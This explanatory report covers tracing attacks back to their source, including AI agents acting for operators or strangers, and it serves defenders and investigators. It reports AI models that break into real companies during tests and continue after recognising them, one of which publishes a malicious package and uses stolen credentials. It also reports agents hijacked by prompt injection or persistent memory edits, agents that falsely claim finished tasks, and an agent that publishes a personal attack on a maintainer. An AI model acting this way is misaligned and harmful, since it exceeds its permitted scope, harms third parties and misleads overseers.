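A mark from a distant router is less likely to survive, because every later router may overwrite it. If the farthest router is d steps away, the chance that a packet arrives with its mark is p(1 − p)^(d−1). The victim needs at least one mark from each router, which is like collecting a full set of cards from random packs: the last few take the longest. To be cautious, Savage and colleagues treat every router's mark as if it were as rare as the farthest one's. They give this bound for the expected number of packets, E(X):

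**E(X) < ln(d) / (p(1 − p)^(d−1))**

On a path of 10 routers with a marking probability of 1/10, the chance of receiving the farthest router's mark is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039, which is one packet in 26. Dividing the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30, by 0.039 gives about 59 packets. The researchers' own figure is 75 because they include a small constant that the formula leaves out. Either number is small for a flood that sends hundreds or thousands of packets a second.

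If each router marked half of all packets, the same formula would give about 2,360 packets, because later routers would overwrite nearly all the marks from distant ones. A probability of 1/1,000 would be almost as bad because the routers would mark very few packets. The best value of p is 1/d. Routers can't know d in advance, so the researchers suggest 1/25, since few internet paths are longer than 25 steps.

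Providers never adopted packet marking widely, and the paper describes several likely reasons. The marks need 72 bits, more than an ordinary packet has room for, so Savage and colleagues compressed them, cut them into eight fragments and put each fragment in a 16-bit field that computers use to reassemble split packets. This raises the number of packets needed to trace a path of 10 routers to nearly 1,300 if each router marks packets with a probability of 1/25. It can also interfere with split packets, which they estimate make up less than 0.25 percent of traffic, and it conflicts with part of IPsec, a set of protocols for securing packets. IPv6 packets don't have the field.

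Botnets are a bigger problem because, when a flood comes from many places, the victim can't easily tell which fragments belong together. Just ten attackers on entirely separate paths could produce about a billion combinations to try, and the Raptor Train botnet had 200,000 devices. Other researchers soon proposed marking schemes that coped better with many attackers, but providers would still have had to change their routers, largely for the benefit of other companies' customers.

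Packet marking also adds little for much of today's hostile traffic. A hijacked TV box uses its real address, so the victim already has more precise information than the marks would provide. At best, marking leads to the participating router nearest the machine that sent the packets, and Savage and colleagues say the attacker may be elsewhere.

### Matching connections by their timing

When the visible source is a hijacked machine, the investigator needs to know who was connected to it. Suppose an intruder logs in to computer A, uses A to log in to B and attacks the victim from B. Someone monitoring B's network can see both the connection from A and the one to the victim, but they are mixed in with thousands of others. If the intruder has encrypted them, comparing their contents won't show that they are linked.

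Zhang and Paxson (2000), in *Detecting Stepping Stones*, compared their timing instead. People type irregularly, and about a quarter of keystrokes come at least half a second after the previous one. When the intruder starts typing again after a pause, data arrives from A and almost immediately leaves for the victim. The detector looks for this pattern as follows:

1. It treats a connection as idle after half a second without new data.
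2. It records when each idle period ends.
3. It counts two idle periods as a match if they end within 80 milliseconds of each other, with the same connection always becoming active first.
4. It flags the pair if the matches amount to at least 30 percent of the idle periods on whichever connection has fewer.

If one connection has 50 idle periods and the other has 40, at least 12 must match. At least two matches must also come in a row if both connections meet at the same machine, or four if there may be other machines between them that the monitor can't see. A further test removes long-lasting connections that have matched by chance.

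Zhang and Paxson tried the detector on a day of login traffic from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. By comparing the unencrypted text, they had found 23 pairs of relayed connections among 3,831 connections, and the detector found 21 of those pairs with no false alarms. In five and a half hours of traffic from the University of California at Berkeley, the detector found 74 pairs, while comparing the text had found 47. It missed five of those 47, most of them very short, but the 32 extra pairs it found were all real. The researchers had used the university's traffic to explore different settings, so these results may overstate the method's accuracy somewhat. They also chose the settings for people who weren't trying to avoid detection.

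An intruder can avoid a match by making B hold every keystroke for 100 milliseconds, a lag the intruder will barely notice. Each idle period on the outgoing connection then ends 100 milliseconds after the corresponding one on the incoming connection, outside the 80-millisecond window. The defender can widen the window, but then unrelated connections begin to match. In the university's traffic, a 160-millisecond window produced 28 false alarms for connections with possible hidden machines between them, while an 80-millisecond window produced none.

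**Padding.** The intruder can also send a steady stream of meaningless data on one of the connections, so that it has no idle periods to match with the other's. Zhang and Paxson suggest that a defender could occasionally delay one connection for half a second and check whether the same gap appears in the other. The intruder might find such a gap difficult to hide.

The biggest surprise was how often people relay their connections for innocent reasons. The university had more than 100 cases a day, virtually all legitimate. One user regularly logged in from Berkeley to a site in Asia and from there back to Berkeley. A match is good evidence that one connection feeds another, but very weak evidence of wrongdoing.

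At best, the method gives the investigator A's address. If A is also a hijacked machine, someone with access to its network has to repeat the work there. The method is poorly suited to residential proxies, which carry a lot of automated traffic without the pauses of human typing. Zhang and Paxson left automated relays for later research. The method also requires monitoring traffic on both sides of the relay, which usually only the internet provider can do for a device in somebody's home.

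### Logs, seized servers and cooperation between providers

Practical tracing relies mostly on records that companies already keep. An investigator tracing an attack through a residential proxy might proceed like this:

1. The victim's log gives the home's address and the time of the attack, and the internet provider matches these to a subscriber.
2. The device in the home, or the provider's traffic records, shows which server was sending it instructions.
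3. The hosting company identifies the customer who rents that server.
4. The server's own records show which customer of the proxy service sent the hostile traffic, if its operator kept any.

Each step depends on a different party, which may want a court order before it helps. Wheeler and Larsen point out that many tracing techniques work only if somebody has prepared for them. For example, an investigator can use a provider's logs only if the provider was already keeping them when the attack happened.

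The NCSC advises the organizations most at risk to use NetFlow records, which list which addresses exchanged traffic, when and how much. Analysts can use these records to look for the machines that send traffic to a known exit node. The records do not include the contents of the traffic, so if a relay was forwarding data for 50 customers during the attack, they may show all 50 incoming connections but not which of them carried the attack.

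Following a long chain is difficult even with good records. *The Fallacy of Attribution to Achieve Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Johnson, 2015) considers a system in which every router logs the packets it handles. Every country and provider would have to take part, since attackers could route their traffic through any that did not. Suppose there are five relays, and each provider has an independent 80 percent chance of having kept the right log and being willing to share it. The investigator would get through all five only about 33 percent of the time. The real odds are probably worse, because an attacker can choose relays in countries that won't cooperate with the victim's.

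Investigators can sometimes avoid the chain by looking for servers that many hijacked devices have in common. The Asocks case began with a tip from a private security researcher to the Dutch cyber security centre, which passed it to the police. After months of work, they traced the network's 200 control servers to a single hosting company in the Netherlands. The company took them offline, voluntarily according to Tech Times and under pressure from investigators according to HotHardware, and the police seized several for forensic analysis. The infected devices were in 163 countries, but the investigators didn't need help from 163 governments to cut them off. (The malware remained on the devices, so a new operator could put them back to work.)

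Google used a similar approach against IPIDEA. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reports that Google worked with Cloudflare, Lumen and other companies that can observe large amounts of internet traffic, and took legal action to remove the network's domains. This cut the pool of available devices by millions.

Finding the control servers is a good way to identify a network and possibly the business behind it, but it is less useful for working out who carried out a particular attack. Asocks claimed to have 100,000 clients, any of whom could have sent the traffic that a victim saw. Resellers add to the problem, because NetNut's records might list only the company that resold the connection. Control servers can also mislead investigators when one group of attackers has taken them over from another.

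According to Johnson, router logs would at best identify the attacking machine, which in an attack through relays probably belongs to an innocent person. Even an attacker who uses no relays may be working from a library or internet café. Seized servers and hosting records can lead investigators to the controlling machine and a customer account, but the name on the account may be false. Investigators may then need other evidence, such as the payment trail in the Treasury case.

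## Who stands behind an AI agent

An investigator who follows a chain of relays back to its start may find an AI agent instead of a person. The agent's operator, though the obvious suspect, may have asked for something harmless, or someone else may have written the instruction that led to the attack. In 2026, AI models broke into several real companies during security tests, and the people running the tests didn't notice for weeks or months.

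### The parties and their records

The model developer trains the language model that an agent uses, while the model vendor hosts it and keeps the account records. One company often does both, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. But some developers publish a model's files for anyone to run. An operator can then host the model privately, and no vendor will have records of what the agent did.

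Up to six parties may have a part in a single action:

| Party | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, including what the model tends to refuse | Its own tests, but not how people use copies hosted elsewhere |
| Model vendor | Access to the model and any filters on it | The customer's account and the text going into and out of the model |
| Operator | The agent's task, tools and permissions | The agent's full log, if the operator kept one |
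| User | Requests within the operator's limits | The agent's replies, which may be wrong |
| Testing contractor, hired to assess a model | The test network and the practice targets | Traffic leaving the test network |
| Author of a text the agent reads | The wording of a web page, email or file | Often nothing, unless the agent sends something back |

Some of these roles overlap. Someone who runs an agent on their own laptop is both operator and user, and a developer and its contractor may share the operator's role during a test. The victim usually sees less than any of them except the author of the text, because the victim's logs cover only the requests that reached its systems.

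### One request, four explanations

Suppose a shop's server records that an address at a cloud company tried eleven wrong passwords on the administrator page, got in with the twelfth and downloaded 300 customer records. An AI agent made the requests. It could have come to do so in at least four ways:

1. The operator ordered the theft.
2. The operator set a careless task. A security tester told the agent to break into a practice copy of the shop, but gave it the real shop's name and left it connected to the internet.
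3. Someone else redirected the agent. The operator had asked it to compare prices, and a web page it read contained hidden instructions to copy the shop's records. This is prompt injection, in which text placed where an agent will read it makes the agent follow someone other than its operator.
4. The agent chose a harmful means to a legitimate goal. The operator wanted a report on the shop's market, and the agent guessed the password to get better data.

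The shop's log could be identical in all four cases, because it records the passwords and the download but not the instructions behind them. The shop should lock the administrator account whichever explanation is true. If it wants to stop the agent from coming back, or to make somebody pay, it needs to know more:

| Explanation | Whom to pursue | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered attack | The operator | The operator's prompts, which the vendor may also have |
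| Careless task | The operator and any contractor, who may stop at once when told | The prompts and the test network's settings |
| Prompt injection | Whoever wrote the hidden text | The pages and messages the agent read beforehand |
| Harmful means | The operator, and perhaps the developer | The agent's log of the steps between the task and the break-in |

Prompt injection carries the greatest risk of misattribution because the address, the cloud account and the vendor's customer record all lead to the operator, who is another victim.

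### An attack that people ordered

People clearly ordered the campaign in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack about 30 organizations. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored, got into a handful of them. The work went roughly like this:

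1. A person entered a target.
2. The agent mapped the target's systems, found a flaw and wrote code to exploit it.
3. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
4. The agent collected passwords and tried them on other internal systems, and a person authorized access to the most sensitive ones.
5. The agent copied and sorted data, and a person approved what to take out.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent worked on a break-in for 1 to 4 hours while people spent 2 to 10 minutes on it. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work overall. That share barely affects who is responsible, because people picked the targets and approved each escalation.

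The victims could have seen thousands of requests, at times several per second, mostly from ordinary open-source tools. That speed is good evidence that software was making the requests, but it doesn't distinguish an attack that someone ordered from the other explanations.

Anthropic had the prompts, but they were misleading. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defenses, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked routine on their own. Their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. It could see only the group's use of Claude, so it would not have known if the group had carried on with another company's model.

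Anthropic's evidence that people directed the attack is fairly detailed, though outsiders can't check it. Its evidence for Chinese state sponsorship is harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't explain in its report how it made the connection. The agent, Claude, kept detailed notes on the campaign, but these also need checking because it often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

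### Tests that reached real companies

Nobody seems to have ordered the break-ins described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that across six of these runs, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into three real organizations.

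The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The contractor Irregular ran the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was open, and the prompt set no limits on where they could look.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor's engineers invented a company name for one test without noticing that a real domain matched it. Nearly all runs stayed inside the simulation, but models from several developers attacked the real domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

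The domain's owner could easily have concluded that several attackers were interested in the company, when all of the attacks came from one contractor's test. The public may have made a similar mistake. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google announced their breaches separately, which looked like four developers losing control of four models. Irregular says they were all the same issue. (The contractor had no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, as ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* points out.)

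*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta told Reuters its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, one by guessing passwords and the other two with credentials it found in a public repository. Criminals use both methods, so the companies could not have told from their logs that the intrusions were part of a test.

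Another of Anthropic's incidents would have been even harder to trace. Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions, which told its developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. The model registered an email address, used it to open an account with PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and published a malicious package under that name. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had run it. One was a scanner at a security company, and the package sent that company's credentials back to the model, which used them to gain further access.

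If the security company had investigated, it could have traced the package to a PyPI account and the account to an email address. Neither would have led to a person, because the model had created both. Looking for someone with a grudge against the company would also have been a mistake, because the model had never encountered the company when it published the package.

The two organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected the break-ins. Irregular, which ran the tests, had missed them too. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Its logs were full of attacks that the models were supposed to make, so an attack on a real company didn't stand out.

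### Whose mistake the tests were

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic called the open connection a misunderstanding between the two companies, and said either could have caught it by checking the network beforehand or watching the logs. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures or safeguards. Irregular said that its instructions gave the practice target's internal addresses and that nobody told the models to attack the real domain. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that the prompt set no limits, since a prompt can give an address without forbidding others.

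Careless preparation explains how the models reached real companies, but not everything they did afterwards. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning and carried on. An internal research model in another test scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. Google says Gemini also stopped. If one model stops and another continues, the developer's training probably matters as well as the contractor's network. Anthropic rightly warns that three incidents in different tests are not a controlled comparison.

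According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google does not consider its incidents misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) and says they caused no damage. Anthropic calls its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it criticizes how far Mythos 5 went to publish the package. These judgments may be fair, but they come from the companies that trained the models. Irregular's account has the same weakness. Woodward, a critic, told The Record that an outside reader could not falsify anything in it.

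Disclosure was also slow. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined in early August to say whether any other clients had been affected. Irregular later said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, but Google did not confirm its incidents until September.

Even a vendor with the full transcript could confuse these tests with the GTG-1002 campaign, because the prompts in both described the work as security testing. GTG-1002 was lying. Anthropic and Irregular were telling the truth about the test but were wrong about what the models could reach. To tell the cases apart, the vendor would need to know who the customer was and whether the target's owner had agreed to the test.

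### Agents that follow strangers

A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the contents of an email or web page as text, and it may follow an instruction from either. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle this when they deal with many people. The team gave six agents email accounts, a command line and a shared chat server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who had administrative control over it. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

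Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Some were vulnerable to people who impersonated the owner. The researchers also report a partial takeover of a system and unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another. The cases where agents obeyed strangers are documented examples of prompt injection, if that term includes any message that makes an agent act for someone other than its operator. The researchers also list failed attempts, including a malicious broadcast to the agents.

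An injected instruction can also outlast the conversation it came in. These agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent's operating instructions and long-term memory in files. The program gives the model these instructions at every turn, and the agent can edit both kinds of file during a conversation. A stranger could therefore persuade an agent on Monday to save an instruction that leads it to send a hostile email on Friday. An investigator who checked only Friday's messages would find the agent following its own files, and might blame the owner.

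Asking the agent what happened may not help, because in several cases agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. A signature proving which operator an agent belongs to wouldn't establish who was responsible either, because a redirected agent could sign its requests as usual. The investigator needs a record of what the agent read, when, and who sent it.

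The researchers were looking for failures, for which one example is enough, so the study doesn't show how often they happen. The agents also had unrestricted use of the command line. A stranger could do much less with an agent that can't send email or run commands. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat an agent's conduct as proof of what its operator wanted.

### Who should answer for an agent's conduct

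Legal scholars disagree about how to assign responsibility when the operator didn't ask for the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law must first be able to tie each of an AI's actions to a human. They call this thin identity and compare it to the rules that require banks to know who their customers are.

In one example, set in 2030, someone lets an agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household's network has been connecting through a defense contractor's network. The household is the visible source, though its owner only tapped "Yes". Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

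Arbel and colleagues also want the law to distinguish one agent from another (thick identity) so that it can penalize the agent itself. They argue that penalties for people won't be enough, because agents make many decisions that no person reviews. They propose the A-corp, a company owned by identifiable people and run by AIs. It would hold money and computing power, authorize its actions with a digital certificate, and lose assets if it broke the law. The AIs in charge would then have a reason to keep the certificate away from other AIs that might misuse it.

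This could help when a business's agent goes wrong while acting openly. It would help much less with an intrusion, since an intruder has no reason to attach a certificate. An injected instruction could also make an agent use an innocent owner's certificate. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal mandates, but a group like GTG-1002 would presumably ignore those too.

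Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would instead divide fault among the parties according to what each controlled, authorized and could foresee, and where the agent departed from its task. In one of his cases, which the New York Times reported, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorized the agent to arrange access, but not to commit him to a payment of that size.

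Yao also discusses a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had let it blog freely and didn't review the post. This is a plausible example of an agent choosing a harmful means to a legitimate goal, since the operator wanted it to contribute to software projects. The maintainer could not tell from the post whether the operator had asked for it.

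California's AB 316 prevents a company or person that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defense. But it doesn't determine how to divide the fault among them. Foreseeability is the hardest part, because neither a user nor a developer can usually predict the exact steps an agent will take. Some scholars reply that the general kind of failure is foreseeable. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but doesn't think it shows how much fault belongs to each party.

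Fault is easier to assign in the test breaches than in most cases. Irregular says it normally checks that an invented name doesn't match a real company, so it had foreseen that risk. Anthropic wrote the prompt and could have confirmed that the network was closed. On Yao's criteria both would probably share the fault, and Anthropic's share might be larger for the runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing a real company. Whoever writes a prompt injection is mainly to blame for it, but an operator whose agent follows it might also bear some fault for giving the agent broad permissions and letting strangers message it.

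Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, are more worried that nobody will be liable. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user can argue the request was lawful. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine the agent's apparent goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards as evidence of fault by the people who built and deployed it. They would not make the AI a legal person.

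Arbel and colleagues treat finding the person in charge as a first step, after which a court could still divide fault as Yao suggests. The main disagreement between these proposals is over whether AIs should face penalties of their own. That matters less to a defender than getting the evidence. Yao relies mainly on the log of exchanges between the agent and the people directing it, which the victim doesn't have. The organizations Claude broke into learned of it only because Anthropic read its own transcripts and told them.

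## Linking an agent to its operator with signatures and planted markers

The organizations that Claude broke into during Anthropic's tests couldn't have worked out from their own logs who was responsible. An operator can make its agent easier to identify by signing the agent's requests, which lets a website check whose key signed them. For agents that don't sign their requests, researchers have proposed planting markers in the text an agent reads, then asking model vendors to search their logs for those markers.

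### How an agent signs a web request

Websites usually recognize a bot by its IP address or its user-agent string, a line of text that a program sends to identify itself. Both are weak evidence, because any program can copy another's user-agent string and cloud providers reassign addresses from one customer to another.

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that uses cryptographic signatures instead. The operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret and uses to make signatures, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

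1. The operator publishes its public key at a web address, normally a standard location on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent signs a short text containing the name of the website it is contacting, the web address of the key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
3. The agent sends the signature and the key's web address along with the request.
4. The website downloads the key from that address, unless it has a recent copy.
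5. The website checks that the key matches the signature and that the signature hasn't expired.

A signature check can return "verified", "invalid" or "unverified". "Unverified" means the website couldn't get the information it needed, perhaps because the operator's server was down. Meunier and Major want websites to treat an unverified signature differently from an invalid one, because a failed download doesn't suggest that the sender did anything wrong.

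A verified signature lets a website block an agent without blocking its IP address. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop and floods a shop with requests from an address it shares with 500 people. If the agent signs its requests, the shop can limit them without affecting the other users.

The shop could still blame the wrong operator if it looks up saved keys without checking which address they came from. Suppose it has saved a key from a.example, and a request signed with that key then arrives, giving b.example as the key's address. The shop will accept the signature and attribute the request to b.example. The owner of b.example can't notice, because the shop never contacts its server. Meunier and Major therefore require websites to look up the address and key together.

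### Adding the user's authority

The signing key may belong to a company that runs agents for millions of people, so a signature alone doesn't show which user an agent is working for or what that user allowed. A delegation credential could add this information. It is a signed statement, from the user or a service that can identify the user, that a particular agent may do certain things for a limited time.

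Suppose Dana lets an agent spend up to $200 on a train ticket before Friday. The agent sends the credential with its signed request, and the ticket seller checks that the signature on the credential is genuine, that the credential names the key the agent used, and that the purchase is within Dana's limits. A credential like this might have prevented the Davos sponsorship that Yao describes, because the organizer could have seen that the agent had no authority to agree to it. It would help less if hidden text on a web page caused Dana's agent to buy the wrong ticket for $190, since the purchase would pass all three checks.

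Standards for delegation are at an early stage. In February, Pauly (2026) asked a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, whether to adopt a draft on distributing signature keys. One of the draft's four methods is delegation through JSON Web Tokens, a common format for signed statements. Meunier and Major leave delegation out of Web Bot Auth and expect a separate document to cover it.

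Meunier and Major allow several parties to sign the same request. In their example, Alice's agent visits a website through a remote browser that runs on another company's server. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds a signature that also covers the agent's. The website can then tell that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it. Neither signature identifies Alice. Meunier and Major advise against giving individuals their own keys, because websites could use the keys to track people.

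### Standards and adoption in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is still a draft, and it is behind schedule. The IETF set up a working group for it on October 23, 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, the group was due to submit its authentication standard for final review by the end of April 2026. IETF records show that it adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on September 1. The current version expires in March 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it. The group was not set up mainly for AI agents. According to the IETF, its proposers called agentic uses "more uncertain and complex" than other uses of bots and left most of them out of the group's scope.

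Some large companies are already involved. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was signing its requests by August 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025). In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose that operators also publish a card stating a bot's identity, purpose and expected request rate. Meunier works for Cloudflare, Kirazci for Amazon and Major for Google.

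It is not yet practical for a website to require signatures because, as Meunier and Major point out, most web requests are unsigned. A website that refused them would turn away most of its traffic.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A hostile agent can leave its requests unsigned. Meunier and Major say that an unsigned request gives a website no information about its sender, who may be a person, an ordinary bot or an attacker. An operator whose signed agent gets blocked can also set up a new web address with a new key. The protocol isn't meant to prevent this, because Meunier and Major designed it for honest operators who want websites to recognize them.

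Anyone who steals a private key can sign as its owner. The fastest way the protocol offers to revoke the key is for the owner to remove the matching public key from its published list, but a website will continue to accept the stolen key until its saved copy of the list expires. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, websites may keep the list for a day. If the owner removes the key at noon, a website that saved the list at 11:59 that morning could accept the thief's signatures until 11:59 the next morning.

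**Reused signatures.** An attacker may be able to reuse an agent's signature without having its key. If the signature covers only the website's name, anyone who sees it can attach it to a different request to the same website until it expires. Encryption hides the signature from most outsiders, but any intermediary that handles the decrypted request can see it. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours and suggest that agents sign more of each request, such as the page they are asking for.

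Even when the key is safe and the request is new, a verified signature shows only that someone holding a key published at a certain web address signed the request, not who caused the conduct. If the agent that guessed the shop's administrator password had signed its requests, the signature would have been equally valid under all four explanations of the break-in. It would have given the shop someone to contact, which is more useful than a cloud company's address, but the shop would still have had to find out what happened.

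### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI company that answers questions partly by reading web pages, of disguising its traffic to get around blocks. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their websites after they blocked its two declared bots. They had also told it to stay away in robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what bots may visit. (Bots can ignore the file.)

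Cloudflare tested the complaint by buying several new domains that no search engine had indexed and the public had no obvious way of finding. It told all bots to stay away and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. When it then asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity described their contents in detail.

Cloudflare reports that when it blocked Perplexity's declared bot, requests followed that were labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac. They came from several networks and from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. When Cloudflare blocked these requests too, Perplexity's answers became less specific. Cloudflare repeated the test with ChatGPT, which stopped when robots.txt disallowed access or when it received a block page.

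Cloudflare then used machine learning and network signals to look for the same disguised program elsewhere. It attributed 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day to Perplexity, on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

Perplexity responded the next day in *Agents or Bots?* (2025), saying that Cloudflare seemed to have confused it with BrowserBase, a company that runs web browsers in the cloud for its customers. It said that the 3 to 6 million requests were unrelated BrowserBase traffic, and that it used the service for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If so, at least 98.5 percent of the traffic that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity came from somebody else. Perplexity also said that Cloudflare had obscured its methods and declined to answer questions about them, and suggested that Cloudflare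 might have wanted publicity.

Perplexity also argued that its assistant isn't a crawler, because it fetches a page only when a user asks a question and doesn't store the page or train on it. This may justify exempting the assistant from robots.txt, but it has no bearing on who sent the disguised requests. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* argues that the company reframed the main accusation without disputing it. That's a little unfair, since Perplexity did dispute the volume of traffic, but it didn't explain how it could describe the test sites.

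The test sites are strong evidence that Perplexity obtained pages it had been told not to read. Almost nobody else had a reason to visit them, and Perplexity's answers contained what was on them. Cloudflare's estimate of 3 to 6 million requests is much weaker evidence, at least for an outsider, because Cloudflare didn't publish the signals it used. Perplexity didn't publish logs to support its figure of 45,000 either. Both companies also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Cloudflare sells protection against bots and Perplexity needs access to websites.

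The two accounts might be partly compatible. If Perplexity reached the test sites through BrowserBase, Cloudflare could have learned to recognize BrowserBase's browsers and then counted other customers' requests as Perplexity's. This is speculation, but the mistake would be similar to blaming one subscriber for all the traffic from a shared address. If BrowserBase and its customers had each signed their requests, as in the example of Alice's agent, Cloudflare could have told the customers apart, though a customer that wanted to disguise its traffic would have had no reason to sign.

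### Planting markers for the vendor to find

Cloudflare could connect Perplexity's answers to visits to its test sites because the sites' content existed nowhere else. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to find the account behind an agent, even if its operator doesn't want to be found.

Working alone, neither the victim nor the model vendor can match an agent's conduct to an account. But an agent usually passes at least some of what it reads to the model, so text that the victim's side has planted can appear in the vendor's log next to an account. Chocron and colleagues call a marker planted for this purpose a canary.

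In their protocol, an authority such as a police force or a platform's abuse team acts for the victim:

1. The authority draws up a list of possible markers that would suit the web pages, messages or files the agent reads.
2. It picks k markers at random, keeps the selection secret, and works them into something the agent is about to read.
3. It records when the agent reads the text, and allows some extra time on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
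4. It sends the k markers and the time window to every vendor that has agreed to take part.
5. Each vendor checks the sessions that were active in that window and lists those that contain at least m of the markers.
6. The vendor investigates the accounts on its list. It can warn or suspend their owners, or pass the result to the authority, possibly under a court order.

The vendor runs the search internally, so the authority doesn't see other customers' sessions. Unlike Web Bot Auth, this method doesn't require agents to register or identify themselves beforehand.

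Planting the markers is easy if the agent answers messages, because the authority can write to it and note the time. If the agent chooses where to go, the authority has to predict where it will be next. An agent working through a company's staff in alphabetical order has an obvious next target, and the authority could put a marked file there that sends an alert when opened. Other agents are harder to predict. A marker in the wrong place doesn't implicate anyone, but the authority learns nothing from it.

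Vendors can already watermark the text their models write with statistical patterns that a detector can recognize. Chocron and colleagues explain that this wouldn't identify an agent's operator, because a watermark shows at best which model wrote a text, and many customers use the same model. To find the operator's account, the vendor needs something to search for in its own records.

### Exact strings and markers of meaning

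The simplest marker is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a message to a customer-support agent. The vendor can find it with an ordinary text search. One marker is enough (k and m are both 1), because a long random code is very unlikely to appear in another session by chance.

When the operator wasn't trying to avoid detection, Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they had put into a conversation and every random identifier they had put on a server under attack. But exact strings can get lost by accident, because a voice agent may mishear a code and a browsing agent may summarize a page before giving it to the model. The researchers tested whether 30 visible markers on web pages survived when a language model condensed the pages. They report only that the eight best markers each survived more than 60 percent of the time.

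Their definition of an exact marker also includes any long enough piece of text that appears in only one session during the time window, so a victim might be able to use text it never intended as a marker. If the agent that broke into the shop had read the stolen customer records, the shop could ask vendors to search for a few lines from them, provided it knew when the theft happened and the vendors still had their logs.

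An operator that rewrites incoming text can destroy exact strings, so Chocron and colleagues also tested markers of meaning, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech, or the kind of organization a web page seems to belong to. These markers can survive rewording, but a text search won't find them, so the vendor needs a classifier, a model trained to recognize each marker.

Features like these are often common. Many callers are angry, so anger alone would match far too many sessions. A particular combination of five or nine features is much rarer, especially within a short time window. A list of 30 features allows 142,506 selections of five and about 14.3 million selections of nine. The operator may know all 30 features but not which ones the authority picked.

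### How well the markers worked

The researchers tested markers of meaning in three settings, playing the parts of the authority, operator and vendor themselves:

- **Web pages.** They added features to some of 10,000 real pages, such as the style of a local business or a hobby site, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages.
- **Conversations.** They generated 200,000 conversations between a user and an agent, each with twelve messages, and added writing habits to the user's side. They used 180,000 unmarked conversations for comparison.
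- **Cyberattacks.** An agent tried to break into fifteen practice websites, some of them marked with the same features as the web pages. The comparison was with 150 unmarked sessions.

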